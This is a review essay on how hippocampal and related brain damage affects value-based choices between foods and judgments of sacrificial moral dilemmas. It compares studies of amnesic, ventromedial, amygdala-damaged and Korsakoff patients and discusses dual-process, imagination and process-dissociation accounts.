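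Animal research supports some role for the hippocampus in this kind of learning. *Role of the hippocampal CA1 region in incremental value learning* reports that switching off part of the hippocampus in mice lowered their learning rate by about 20%. The size of that reduction suggests that other brain regions contribute much of this learning. Patt, Palombo and colleagues reanalysed brain scans of healthy people doing the jumpsuit task and proposed that people learn in two ways in parallel, from rewards for their own choices and from observing what happens. The hippocampus may contribute mainly to the second.

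### Knowing what something was like

People can like something without recalling why. Turnbull and colleagues describe an experiment with a profoundly amnesic man known as Boswell, who met people acting out "good", "neutral" and "bad" characters. A week later, researchers showed him photographs of one of these people and a stranger, and asked which person he would like best. He picked the good character almost 80% of the time and the bad one almost never, although he could recall nothing about any of them.

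Boswell's task was fairly easy because each character behaved consistently. A general feeling of liking is less useful when someone is generous with money but unreliable about deadlines, since the right choice then depends on what one needs from them. It may also be less useful after a single meeting. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2020) describe evidence that people need a detailed episodic memory of meeting someone to decide sensibly whether to deal with them again.

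Most of a patient's preferences, however, formed before the brain damage, over hundreds of experiences. Someone who has eaten apples for fifty years can know whether they like apples without remembering a particular one. Experiments with familiar foods can therefore test how people compare values without requiring them to learn new ones.

### Choosing between familiar foods

In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, Bakkour and colleagues (2019) first studied 30 healthy young adults. Participants showed how much they valued each of 60 snacks by bidding up to $3 for it. Then, in a brain scanner, they chose between two snacks at a time, knowing they would receive one of their choices. For comparison, they also judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was mostly blue or yellow.

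Participants took longer to decide when two snacks were close in value and when the numbers of blue and yellow dots were nearly equal. Activity in the hippocampus increased with decision time more strongly for snacks than for dots. The areas showing this effect overlapped with those that were active when the same people recognised objects they had seen two days earlier, and the effect remained after the researchers accounted for the difficulty of each choice. Brain scans alone cannot show whether people need the hippocampus to make these choices.

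Bakkour and colleagues therefore tested six amnesic patients and 14 healthy people of similar age. Judging by their ages and test scores, the patients were the same six who had tried to learn about four players in jumpsuits. Participants rated 30 foods from 0 to 10 and then chose between two foods at a time. The researchers left out any food that a participant could not name.

The patients' choices clearly followed their own ratings, so they were not guessing. But they chose the lower-rated food more often than healthy people did (p = 0.0008) and took almost twice as long to choose. With the dots, they were about as fast and accurate as healthy people, so the slowing was specific to food. The extra time did not make their choices more consistent. According to Bakkour and colleagues, patients with ventromedial damage also choose inconsistently but are not slower.

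Unlike dot judgments, food choices require people to recognise each food and know something about it, as well as value it. One patient, who had lost part of his left temporal lobe, had severe difficulty naming objects, although leaving out misnamed foods should have reduced the problem. The ratings may also have been unreliable. A patient who forgot how he had rated earlier foods might use the scale inconsistently, and his choices would then match his ratings poorly even if the choices were consistent with each other. The two groups used the scale in similar ways overall, but this does not show that each patient's ratings were reliable.

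### How evidence adds up to a choice

Bakkour and colleagues explain the results with a theory called evidence accumulation. Take a person choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar:

1. The person starts with a running total of zero.
2. A piece of evidence, or sample, comes to mind. If it favours the apple, it adds 1 to the total. If it favours the chocolate, it subtracts 1.
3. The person keeps sampling until the total reaches a threshold, such as +3 for the apple or −3 for the chocolate.
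4. They choose whichever option has reached its threshold.

If five samples favour, in order, apple, apple, chocolate, apple and apple, the running total goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and the person picks the apple. The next table shows the average results with these thresholds.

| Samples favouring the apple | Average number of samples needed | Chance of choosing the apple |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 | 98% |
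| 60% | 8.1 | 77% |
| 50% | 9.0 | 50% |

Weak evidence makes choices slower and less predictable. Raising the threshold would make choices more reliable, but the person would need more samples. Bakkour and colleagues' model works the same way, except that evidence arrives continuously and the threshold can fall over time.

Flickering dots supply new evidence many times a second, but a picture of an apple does not change, so any further evidence has to come from the person choosing. They might think about how sweet apples are, remember eating one, or imagine eating one now. Bakkour and colleagues propose that the hippocampus helps to produce this internal evidence.

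Patients were slower and less consistent when choosing between foods, which is what we would expect if their samples were less informative. Slower sampling alone would lengthen their decisions without making them less consistent. In the table, a fall from 80% to 60% nearly doubles the number of samples needed and makes the less favoured option much more likely to win. Bakkour and colleagues suspect that patients keep trying to produce useful evidence, fail, and rely instead on a rough sense of how much they like each food.

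The researchers allow that the patients may instead have used a simple rule, choosing quickly when they strongly liked or disliked one of the foods and otherwise choosing slowly and more or less at random. Evidence accumulation fitted healthy people's choices much better than this rule did, but the patients' response times partly matched what the rule predicts. The experiment also cannot show whether the missing evidence would have come from episodic memory, imagination or comparing the foods' features.

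### Do the patients' preferences contradict each other?

Another way to measure consistency is to compare a person's choices with each other, which avoids the problem of unreliable ratings. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person who picks a Rolo over a Bounty, a Bounty over a Mars bar, and a Mars bar over a Rolo has chosen intransitively, so none of the three can be the favourite.

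In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose between candy bars in all 190 possible pairs of 20 bars. Participants knew they would receive the bar they chose on one random trial. For comparison, they also judged which of two numbers was larger. The main group had epilepsy with hippocampal sclerosis, a scarring and shrinkage of the hippocampus. The researchers counted how many of the 1,140 possible sets of three bars produced intransitive choices.

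| Group | People | Intransitive sets, candy bars | Intransitive sets, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy with hippocampal sclerosis | 31 | 6.07% | 0.50% |
| Epilepsy originating outside the temporal lobe | 30 | 3.37% | 1.00% |
| Healthy | 30 | 2.75% | 0.14% |

Someone choosing at random would average 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three choices are circular. The choices of patients with hippocampal damage were therefore far from random, but they contradicted themselves about twice as often as healthy people did. The patients were also slower on average, so they were not simply rushing.

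Forgetting earlier choices does not seem to explain the patients' extra contradictions. Healthy people might have avoided contradictions by remembering their earlier choices, so Enkavi and colleagues looked at how far apart the three choices in each set were. Contradictions were more common when the choices were further apart, but the increase was similar in patients and the other groups.

The number task was a weak control because almost everyone found it easy, so the patients might have had trouble with any difficult comparison, not just comparisons of value. Among 16 patients with damage on one side, those with a larger difference in volume between the two hippocampi tended to make more contradictory choices (a rank correlation of 0.68), which strengthens the link with the hippocampus. But most of the 31 patients had damage on only one side, and memory problems vary widely in this condition,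 so few are likely to have had amnesia as severe as K.C.'s. The result is therefore better evidence about hippocampal damage than about the loss of episodic memory.

### Stable preferences, unreliable choices

People with settled preferences can still make contradictory choices. Someone who slightly prefers Rolos to Mars bars will sometimes pick the Mars bar if their judgment is a little unreliable, and a few such slips among close favourites are enough to produce circular choices. Enkavi and colleagues simulated people with fixed preferences and added random error to each judgment. The simulation matched the patients' rate of contradictions when error made up about 30% of the value that each person assigned to a bar.

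K.C.'s choices about delayed money may have been so orderly partly because an offer of money states the amount, whereas a picture of a candy bar leaves people to think of the taste, the texture and how much they feel like eating it. However, the money tasks were not designed to detect occasional contradictory choices, so they could have missed a modest loss of consistency.

People with hippocampal damage can therefore keep their preferences but apply them more slowly and less reliably, especially when two options are close in value. It is less certain that their preferences stay the same over time, because no patient in Bakkour's or Enkavi's experiment chose between the same two foods twice. If patients repeated all the choices a week later, random error should change which choices contradict each other but leave the ranking of the foods much the same. A change in the ranking would suggest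 that their preferences had drifted.

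## How do people with amnesia judge sacrificing one person to save several?

Psychologists have also asked people with amnesia about life-and-death choices, such as whether they would kill one person to save several. If Darwin was right about moral judgment, these people should give unusual answers. Their answers were normal in the earliest of the three main studies, but in the other two they were less willing than healthy people to accept the sacrifice.

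### The dilemmas

The best-known set of scenarios for testing brain-damaged patients comes from *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007). Koenigs and colleagues adapted the scenarios from earlier work by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. Each of the 50 scenarios ends with a question about whether the participant would do something to achieve a stated purpose, so answering yes always means agreeing to act.

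| Class | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | A farm worker can steer a harvester down a path with twenty bushels of turnips instead of ten |
| Impersonal | 11 | Someone short of money finds a rich person's wallet and considers keeping the cash |
| Personal, low-conflict | 8 | A driver could leave an injured hiker by the road to keep blood off the car's leather seats |
| Personal, high-conflict | 13 | A submarine captain could shoot a dying crew member so that the oxygen lasts for everyone else |

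Personal scenarios involve actions that provoke a strong emotional reaction. Ten healthy people rated the emotional impact of these actions on a scale from 1 to 7, giving them an average of 5.9, compared with 3.0 for the actions in impersonal scenarios. Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal scenarios according to how people without ventromedial damage had answered them. In the eight low-conflict scenarios, everyone in this group gave the same answer, except for one person in one scenario. In the 13 high-conflict scenarios, people disagreed and took longer to answer. The two kinds were about equally upsetting, so the high-conflict scenarios are hard because there are serious reasons to say both yes and no.

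Accepting the harm in a high-conflict scenario is called a utilitarian response, after the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Rejecting it is called a deontological response, after the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The labels describe people's answers, not their reasons. Someone might shoot the crew member to save the most people, because he will die anyway, or because a captain has a duty to the crew. Someone else might refuse on principle or because they could not bear to pull the trigger.

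Koenigs and colleagues gave the scenarios to six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 12 patients with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. In all 13 high-conflict scenarios, the ventromedial patients accepted the harm at a higher rate than either comparison group. Their answers to the other scenarios were normal. The hippocampus is closely connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so researchers wanted to know whether hippocampal damage would also change people's answers.

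### Normal judgments in the earliest study

In *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (2016), Craver, Keven and colleagues found that people with episodic amnesia judged moral dilemmas much as healthy people did. Gao and colleagues cite this study as evidence that K.C.'s moral decision-making was spared. If people needed to recall or imagine events in their own lives to judge a dilemma normally, K.C. should have had trouble.

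K.C.'s other brain damage makes the result harder to interpret. He had damage to the left orbitofrontal cortex, and scans had shown shrinkage of the left amygdala, which is involved in emotional reactions. The frontal damage might have made him more willing to accept a sacrifice while the hippocampal damage made him less willing, so that his answers looked normal. No direct evidence shows that this happened, and the patients in Koenigs's study had frontal damage on both sides, not just the left. Still, K.C.'s normal result is better evidence that people can judge dilemmas without episodic memory than that hippocampal damage has no effect on their judgments.

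### Fewer sacrifices in London

In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested patients with much more limited damage. They compared five men aged 27 to 70, who had memory loss after limbic encephalitis, with 11 healthy men of similar age and intellectual ability. The patients' left hippocampi were about 17% smaller than the healthy men's, and their right hippocampi about 12% smaller. Their amygdalae were of normal size, and whole-brain scans showed no consistent loss elsewhere.

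The patients' amnesia was also much milder than K.C.'s. When they described events from their own lives, they gave an average of 33 episodic details, compared with 51 for a separate healthy group. They recognised words and faces they had recently seen about as well as healthy people did.

McCormick and colleagues used the same 50 scenarios, with small changes for British readers, such as pounds instead of dollars. Participants read each scenario on two screens at their own pace. They then had 25 seconds to read and answer a question on a third screen about what they would do. The researchers also measured emotional arousal through skin conductance. They rescaled each person's readings so that differences in skin would not affect the comparison, which is why some averages are negative.

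| Class | Yes answers, patients | Yes answers, healthy men | Skin conductance, patients | Skin conductance, healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 57.8% | 61.6% | 0.28 | −0.26 |
| Impersonal | 54.5% | 59.5% | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Personal, low-conflict | 0% | 2.7% | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Personal, high-conflict | 33.8% | 65.0% | 0.68 | −0.01 |

On average, the patients accepted the harm in four or five of the 13 high-conflict scenarios, and the healthy men accepted it in eight or nine. The two groups' answers differed significantly only in this class of scenario.

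Forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference. The final screen repeated the proposed action and its purpose, so a patient who had forgotten the details of the submarine could still see that killing one man would save the others. Nobody reported losing track of a scenario. The patients also had no general tendency to say no, since they said yes to the non-moral questions about as often as the healthy men did.

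The patients' normal results in the other two moral classes are less informative than they look. Healthy men almost never accepted the harm in low-conflict scenarios, so the patients could hardly have refused more often. The impersonal class mixes sacrifices, such as diverting a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, with minor wrongs, such as keeping the money from a found wallet. The patients' average could therefore be normal even if they were unusually reluctant to divert the trolley. It is unclear whether they object to sacrificing people in general or only to killing someone with their own hands.

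The patients' skin conductance was higher than the healthy men's in every class, including the questions about turnips. Because of a technical fault, this comparison included only ten healthy men. The gap between the groups did not vary significantly between classes, so greater arousal cannot by itself explain why the patients' answers differed only in the high-conflict scenarios. Arousal might sway people only when they are torn between two answers, but this experiment did not test that.

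### Unusual compared with whom?

McCormick and colleagues also describe their patients' approach as strikingly opposite to that of the ventromedial patients from Iowa, who had accepted the sacrifice 70.5% of the time. But the healthy people in the two experiments differed from each other just as much.

Koenigs and colleagues found that the odds of accepting the harm were 4.7 times as high for ventromedial patients as for healthy people. An acceptance rate of 70.5% among the patients means odds of about 2.39 to 1. Dividing by 4.7 gives healthy people odds of about 0.51 to 1, or a rate of roughly 34%.

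| Share of high-conflict sacrifices accepted | Iowa | London |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | About 34% | 65.0% |
| Patients | 70.5% (ventromedial damage) | 33.8% (hippocampal damage) |

The London patients thus accepted about as many sacrifices as healthy people in Iowa, and the healthy London men accepted nearly as many as the ventromedial patients. The reason is unclear. All the London participants were men, whereas half of the ventromedial patients were women. Koenigs and colleagues also matched their comparison groups for gender. The two experiments took place in different countries, about ten years apart.

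The patient groups still differed from their own comparison groups in opposite directions. The London patients and healthy men were alike in sex, age and ability and took the same test, so the difference between them is the best evidence in the study. But if those 11 healthy men happened to be unusually willing to accept a sacrifice, the patients would look more reluctant than they really were. The result therefore needed a second test with different patients and a new comparison group.

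### A second group of reluctant patients

In *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, the Boston group (Hunsberger, Keane and Verfaellie, 2021) asked amnesic patients with medial temporal damage and healthy people whether harmful actions in high-conflict dilemmas were morally acceptable. They used a personal and an abstract version of the question. They expected the personal version to make people mentally simulate the situation, which the patients would find difficult, so the patients should have given unusual answers to that version but normal answers to the abstract one.

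This prediction failed, because the framing made no difference to either group. All the patients were less willing than healthy people to accept the harm, except one whose damage extended into the amygdala on both sides. The patients also rated the actions as more emotionally intense than healthy people did, which fits the higher skin conductance measured in London.

The result makes it less likely that the London finding was due to an unusual comparison group, but it does little to show whether poor imagination was responsible. If patients refuse because they cannot picture the situation, a question that encourages people to picture it should affect them differently from healthy people. The personal framing changed neither group's answers, however, so it may have failed to make anyone imagine more.

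McCormick and colleagues' 2018 review describes an experiment in which participants learned that someone had done something morally wrong. Patients with hippocampal damage then changed their opinion of that person's character more than healthy people did, while those with ventromedial damage hardly changed theirs. Hippocampal damage may therefore make people react more strongly to wrongdoing in general, although judging a person's character is a different task from deciding whether to sacrifice someone.

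### Why do the studies disagree?

For comparison, the table also includes the Iowa study of ventromedial patients and a study of people with Korsakoff's syndrome, *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* (Oudman, van Stigt Thans and colleagues, 2020).

| Study | Brain damage | Question | Patients' answers compared with healthy people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craver and colleagues | Hippocampi and other regions | What is morally acceptable? | Similar |
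| McCormick and colleagues | Hippocampi, with no consistent loss elsewhere | Would you do it? | Fewer sacrifices accepted |
| Hunsberger and colleagues | Medial temporal lobe, including both amygdalae in one patient | Is it morally acceptable? (Personal and abstract versions) | Fewer sacrifices accepted, except by that patient |
| Koenigs and colleagues | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides | Would you do it? | More sacrifices accepted |
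| Oudman and colleagues | Korsakoff's syndrome | What should you do? | Similar |

McCormick and colleagues suggested that their result differed from Craver's because the question was worded differently. Asking what is morally acceptable invites an abstract answer, whereas asking "would you" makes people think about committing the act themselves, which could overwhelm a patient with emotion. This was a reasonable idea in 2016, but the Boston results count against it, because Hunsberger and colleagues also asked what was acceptable and most of their patients were still reluctant. Wording may have some influence, since no one has put both questions to the same patients, but it probably doesn't account for the whole disagreement.

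The severity of amnesia cannot explain this difference either. If losing episodic memory were enough to make people reject sacrifices, K.C. should have been more reluctant than the London patients, who could still describe their past in some detail, but only the London patients were unusually reluctant. This suggests that the reluctance comes from some other effect of hippocampal damage, or that K.C.'s additional damage concealed it.

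Damage outside the hippocampus is a better explanation. McCormick and colleagues point out that Craver's patients may have had damage to the amygdala, while their own patients had normal-sized amygdalae. If the strong emotional reaction that makes patients refuse requires an intact amygdala, people with damage to both the hippocampus and the amygdala might give ordinary answers. The Boston exception fits this explanation well, but it is only one person, and scans had shown shrinkage of K.C.'s amygdala only on the left. Frontal damage could have had a similar effect in K.C., but it would not explain normal answers from anyone in Craver's study whose frontal lobes were intact.

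The way researchers present the dilemmas may matter too. The London patients had to follow a written story over several screens. McCormick and colleagues proposed testing whether such patients would answer normally if they could see the scenario in pictures throughout. Oudman and colleagues ran a similar test, showing ten dilemmas as cartoons and reading the stories aloud to 20 people with Korsakoff's syndrome and 20 healthy people. Most people accept the action in five of these dilemmas and reject it in the other five. Over all ten, both groups gave the deontological answer about 70% of the time.

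But the pictures may not explain this normal result. The patients did worse than healthy people on a short test of frontal function, as people with Korsakoff's syndrome often do. Oudman and colleagues had expected them to accept more harm than healthy people, both because of these frontal problems and because heavy drinkers had done so in earlier research. Frontal damage and memory loss could again have had opposite effects that cancelled out. To find out whether pictures help, researchers would have to give the same patients both versions of the task.

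Research on Alzheimer's disease provides some indirect evidence. The systematic review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* includes a study of 26 people with Alzheimer's disease, 26 with frontotemporal dementia and 26 healthy people. The study used two well-known dilemmas, one about diverting a trolley and the other about pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. The people with frontotemporal dementia had trouble with quick, emotional moral judgments, but those with Alzheimer's disease did not. Two dilemmas can reveal a severe problem with moral judgment, but they are a poor test for the moderate reluctance that McCormick and colleagues found across 13 dilemmas.

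Craver's study could also have missed a real difference, because healthy people's judgments of these dilemmas vary so much. The healthy London men's acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points. A man who accepted 33.8% of the sacrifices, the patients' average, would be about 1.7 standard deviations below the healthy average, and comparing him alone with the 11 healthy men would not show a statistically significant difference.

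## Do those judgments come from principle, emotion or limited imagination?

The patients in London and Boston who refused to sacrifice one person for several may have followed a rule against killing, found the idea too upsetting, or failed to appreciate how much good the sacrifice would do. A yes or no answer cannot show which, so researchers have looked to a general theory of moral judgment, the patients' own explanations and people with other kinds of brain damage.

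### The dual-process theory

In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed the dual-process theory of moral judgment, in which two kinds of mental process compete when people judge a dilemma. A fast emotional reaction against harming someone favours refusal, while slower reasoning about harms and benefits favours sacrificing one person to save more. The theory explains why most people would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley and save the same number. Pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional reaction.

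The theory gained important support from the Iowa patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, who accepted more sacrifices than healthy people. All six had abnormally weak skin conductance responses to emotionally charged pictures, and a clinical psychologist rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. According to Koenigs and colleagues, people with this kind of damage still know the social and moral rules, so they can see that it is wrong to abandon an injured hiker to protect a car's leather seats. But they don't feel the usual horror at killing someone to save the most people.

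This finding also suggests that emotion helps cause moral judgments. If healthy people felt horror only because they had already judged an act to be wrong, losing the emotion should not have changed the patients' answers, but it apparently did.

Other support comes from healthy people. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* describes experiments in which people with greater working memory capacity accepted more sacrifices. A second mental task slowed people's utilitarian responses but not their other responses, which suggests that utilitarian ones require more deliberate thought.

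Critics reply that a person can accept a sacrifice without reasoning carefully, because harming people doesn't bother them much. In the brain-imaging experiment reported in *Cold or calculating?*, people who gave highly counterintuitive utilitarian responses tended to enjoy effortful thinking, but they also tended to score higher on psychoticism, a trait associated with low empathic concern. Only psychoticism was linked to lower activity during those responses in a brain region involved in empathic concern and guilt. These results suggest that people can reach the same answer through careful thought or through low concern for others.

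Patients with ventromedial damage still feel some emotion. Koenigs and colleagues note that they reject unfair offers of money more often than healthy people do, apparently out of poorly controlled anger. The theory therefore needs to specify which emotions matter. Weak concern for others would explain the Iowa results, but a general lack of emotion would not fit the patients' anger.

### The imagination explanation

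McCormick and colleagues adapted the dual-process theory to explain why their hippocampal patients refused. Their argument has four premises:

1. The thought of killing someone produces an immediate aversion.
2. Healthy people can overcome this aversion by picturing the scene and its consequences, including the people they would save.
3. Hippocampal damage makes it hard to picture either.
4. Hippocampal damage leaves the aversion intact.

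If all four are true, the aversion should dominate and patients should refuse more often. McCormick and colleagues extend the argument to ventromedial patients, who also imagine scenes poorly but have lost the aversion, which leaves them only the number of survivors to judge by.

The second premise is the most doubtful. In 2012 Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene found that healthy people who tend to think in pictures accepted fewer sacrifices, and that disrupting people's visual imagery led them to accept more. They proposed that people picture the victim more vividly than those who would be saved. On this evidence, patients who imagine poorly should accept more sacrifices than healthy people. McCormick and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but suggest that picturing the future helps healthy people get past their first reaction.

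It is also unclear why anyone would need to picture the survivors. The question on the screen stated the purpose of the killing, and the patients could reason normally. If ventromedial patients can count the survivors without picturing them well, hippocampal patients should be able to as well. The explanation works only if imagining the survivors makes their lives matter more to the person deciding. K.C. and others with amnesia gave normal weight to later rewards that they could not imagine enjoying, so people do not always need to imagine an outcome to give it weight. Lives may differ from money in this respect, but nobody has shown that they do.

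### What the patients said

After the task, McCormick and colleagues asked participants how they had decided and whether they had pictured the scenes. Most of the healthy men described feeling horror at the killing and then considering the lives they would save. They also said they had pictured the high-conflict scenarios in more detail than the others. Most of the patients had not done this. They described a gut feeling about what was right or wrong in each scenario.

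During the task, the healthy men also worked out rules about when a sacrifice was excusable. One rule allowed killing a soldier who was already fatally wounded, and another allowed a sacrifice by an elected leader responsible for everyone's well-being. None of the patients reported such a strategy, even though they gave more deontological responses. This is a good reason not to assume that a response called deontological comes from a principle.

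These interviews fit the imagination explanation, but they depended on memory. Participants had just answered 50 questions, and the patients may have forgotten how they reached their answers or what they had pictured. Someone who cannot recall how they made a decision might well attribute it to gut feeling.

Memory loss could also have affected the decisions themselves. To develop a rule about wounded soldiers, a person has to connect each case with earlier ones. The patients may have been able to reason about exceptions but unable to build on what they had decided ten scenarios before. In that case, the gap between the groups should have started small and grown during the task, whereas limited imagination should have produced a gap from the first dilemma.

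### Were the patients overwhelmed by emotion?

The patients' higher skin conductance gives little support to the fourth premise, because most of the difference between the groups was already present in the non-moral scenarios and so had little to do with killing.

McCormick and colleagues regard the arousal as a reaction to the task, because patients like these usually have normal bodily responses and these men's amygdalae were a normal size. Relatives also said the men had become more easily overwhelmed since their illness. But a long test could overwhelm someone who knows his memory is poor, whatever the questions are about.

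Feelings from earlier scenarios may also have carried over into later ones. McCormick and colleagues cite evidence that negative emotions last longer in people with hippocampal damage. The scenarios came in mixed order, so a patient might still have been upset by the submarine scenario when he reached the one about turnips. This would explain the high arousal in every class of scenario, and emotion could still have influenced the difficult decisions. Testing the non-moral scenarios on a separate day would show whether the arousal had carried over.

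### People who imagined even less

Craver and colleagues reported normal results, which are a serious problem for the imagination explanation because K.C. could barely imagine anything in his own future. McCormick and colleagues can reply that amygdala damage may have weakened the aversion in Craver's patients.

If so, some of them might even have given unusually utilitarian answers, and there is some sign of this. *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022) notes that a minority of Craver's patients accepted substantially more sacrifices than usual, as did the Boston patient with damage to both amygdalae.

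However, McCormick's reply makes the explanation harder to test, because poor imagination can now be compatible with too many refusals, a normal number or too few, depending on how much aversion remains. A fair test would measure each patient's imagination and emotional reactions separately and predict the patient's answers before seeing them.

Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane concluded that people need episodic simulation to evaluate an action's consequences, even though a personal question meant to encourage imagination had made no difference in Boston. The patients' reluctance fits that conclusion, but a stronger emotional reaction could also explain it.

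### Refusal after damage to the amygdala

Van Honk and colleagues studied five people in South Africa with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that had damaged their basolateral amygdala. In rats, this part of the amygdala helps guide choices by the value of their outcomes. The comparison group was 11 healthy people from the same area, matched for age, IQ, social background and religion. A local assistant gave everyone the 50 Iowa scenarios in their own Afrikaans dialect.

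The five answered the non-moral questions normally. But in dilemmas about sacrificing someone, their acceptance rate was 61 percentage points lower than the healthy group's, and even the most willing of them accepted fewer sacrifices than any healthy person. None of the five would divert the trolley or test a vaccine that would kill one person and save millions. All 11 healthy people would divert the trolley, and ten would test the vaccine.

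In interviews about the trolley problem, the five participants understood the consequences of their decision. Four said they could not make the sacrifice because it was too distressing or painful; in their words, it "hurts too much". The fifth could not explain her decision but said it felt like the best thing to do.

These answers resemble those of the London patients, but this group's damage was centred on the amygdala, not the hippocampus. People can therefore refuse sacrifices, and cite their feelings, for reasons other than hippocampal damage. Poor imagination could still explain the London patients' answers. Van Honk and colleagues did not measure how well the five South African participants could picture the scenes, so their study does not rule out poor imagination in that group either.

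Van Honk and colleagues distinguish between two ways of valuing an action. They prefer this to the distinction between emotion and reason, since wanting to save the five people on the track also requires caring about them. In model-free valuation, an action's value is learned from past experience. Pushing people has usually led to pain and punishment, so it feels bad even when it would save lives. In model-based valuation, a person works out what the action would lead to and values it accordingly. Van Honk and colleagues think basolateral damage leaves people relying on model-free valuation, and McCormick and colleagues suggest something similar about their own patients.

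The interviews complicate this account, because the five people could predict the outcome. Their difficulty must have been in giving it enough weight. They also seemed to give outcomes little weight in an earlier trust game, where they invested twice as much in strangers as healthy people did, even though they didn't expect a fair return. Their disregard for outcomes in both settings looks more like a general feature of how they choose than a moral rule.

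More than half of the participants with amnesia would encourage the use of a vaccine that protects many people but makes a few ill, about the same proportion as in the healthy group, so their refusals were not absolute either. That case involves no physical act against an identifiable victim, so it may provoke less distress.

The findings also complicate McCormick's assumption, in replying to Craver, that amygdala damage weakens the aversion to harm. The findings and the assumption could be compatible because, in animals, the basolateral amygdala inhibits the central-medial amygdala. Damage to the basolateral part alone might therefore strengthen the aversion, whereas damage to most of the amygdala might weaken it. But this remains a guess, because the patients who accepted more sacrifices had less selective damage.

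### The same answers for different reasons

The study of 20 people with Korsakoff's syndrome shows that an answer alone can be misleading. The patients accepted about as many sacrifices as healthy people. Oudman and colleagues also asked everyone to justify their choices, and scored the reasons using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Reasons based on reward or punishment received one point, those based on law or other people's expectations received two, and those based on the person's own considered principles received three.

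In the five dilemmas where most people accept the action, the patients' reasons scored about 0.7 points lower on average. They more often mentioned punishment or personal gain. In the five dilemmas where most people refuse, the difference was smaller and not significant. The patients also gave less mature reasons in 20 everyday cases, such as taking the last seat on a crowded bus, although their answers were again similar to those of healthy people. Oudman and colleagues point out that one person may refuse to harm someone out of fear of punishment and another out of empathy.

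The scores may partly reflect how well people explain themselves. The experimenter read each story only once, so a patient might have forgotten a detail that had influenced the answer. Some of the difference may also predate the amnesia. *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?* (Vlot, Postma and Oudman, 2023) compared another 20 patients with 20 healthy people. The patients said they would do about five of 20 questionable everyday things, and the healthy people about two. Patients who reported more past crime were more willing to do these things.

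Vlot and colleagues had predicted this greater willingness and described it as a utilitarian bias. But jumping a queue because one is in a hurry benefits only oneself, so selfishness would be a better description. Heavy drinking could also have affected the results. *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues, 2012) found that 20 people with alcohol dependence gave more utilitarian responses than 20 healthy people. The Korsakoff results are therefore good evidence that answers and reasons can vary independently, but weak evidence about how memory loss affects either.

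### Separating concern for outcomes from aversion to harm

Standard dilemmas don't distinguish between several reasons for refusing. Someone might say no because of a rule, because the act horrifies them, or because they doubt that the plan would work. They might also prefer to do nothing when the stakes are high. Relatives of the London patients said the men had become more dependent and showed less initiative, so a preference for inaction is a real possibility. The men said yes at a normal rate when asked about turnips, but little was at stake in those answers, so they don't rule this out.

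In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method called process dissociation to separate two of these influences, concern for outcomes and aversion to harm. Participants judge each harmful act in two versions, for example killing a man to save a crew and killing him to spare the crew some discomfort. The benefit outweighs the harm only in the first version, so concern for outcomes favours the act only there, while aversion to harm counts against it in both.

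The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability U. When it does not, aversion to harm leads the person to refuse with probability D:

refusals when the harm is not worthwhile = U + (1 − U) × D

refusals when the harm is worthwhile = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D. Suppose two people both refuse 60% of worthwhile harms, but one refuses 90% of the other harms and the other only 70%. The first has a U of 0.30 and a D of 0.86, and the second has a U of 0.10 and a D of 0.67. They refuse equally often in standard dilemmas, but the first person cares more about both outcomes and harm.

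The existing London data cannot settle the question. If this calculation used the low-conflict scenarios as the harms that are not worthwhile, the patients would have a U of 0.34 and a D of 1.00, and the healthy men a U of 0.62 and a D of 0.93. The patients would seem to give less weight to outcomes, as the imagination explanation predicts. But anyone who refuses every low-conflict act automatically gets a D of 1, so their answers to the high-conflict scenarios can affect only U. The low-conflict scenarios also describe different acts from the high-conflict ones.

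Process dissociation also cannot distinguish aversion to harm from a preference for inaction, because refusing to cause harm always means doing nothing. In 2017 Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model (consequences, norms, inaction) to separate the two. It adds dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action, such as a duty to rescue someone.

| Version of the dilemma | Choice based on consequences | Choice based on the norm | Choice based on a preference for inaction |
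|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, and acting does more good than harm | Act | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Norm forbids acting, and acting does more harm than good | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Norm requires acting, and acting does more good than harm | Act | Act | Do nothing |
| Norm requires acting, and acting does more harm than good | Do nothing | Act | Do nothing |

Standard sacrificial dilemmas all use the first version, where following the norm and preferring inaction lead to the same choice, so the model uses the pattern of answers across all four versions. In the model, consequences decide the answer with probability C. If they don't, the norm decides with probability N. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and otherwise acts. In the first version, the chance of acting is therefore C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

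Nobody appears to have used either method with people who have amnesia. If patients refuse because they cannot appreciate the benefits, they should have a low C. A stronger aversion to breaking moral norms should raise N, and a tendency to avoid difficult decisions should raise I. Five patients would give only rough estimates, but these would still be more informative than another count of refusals.

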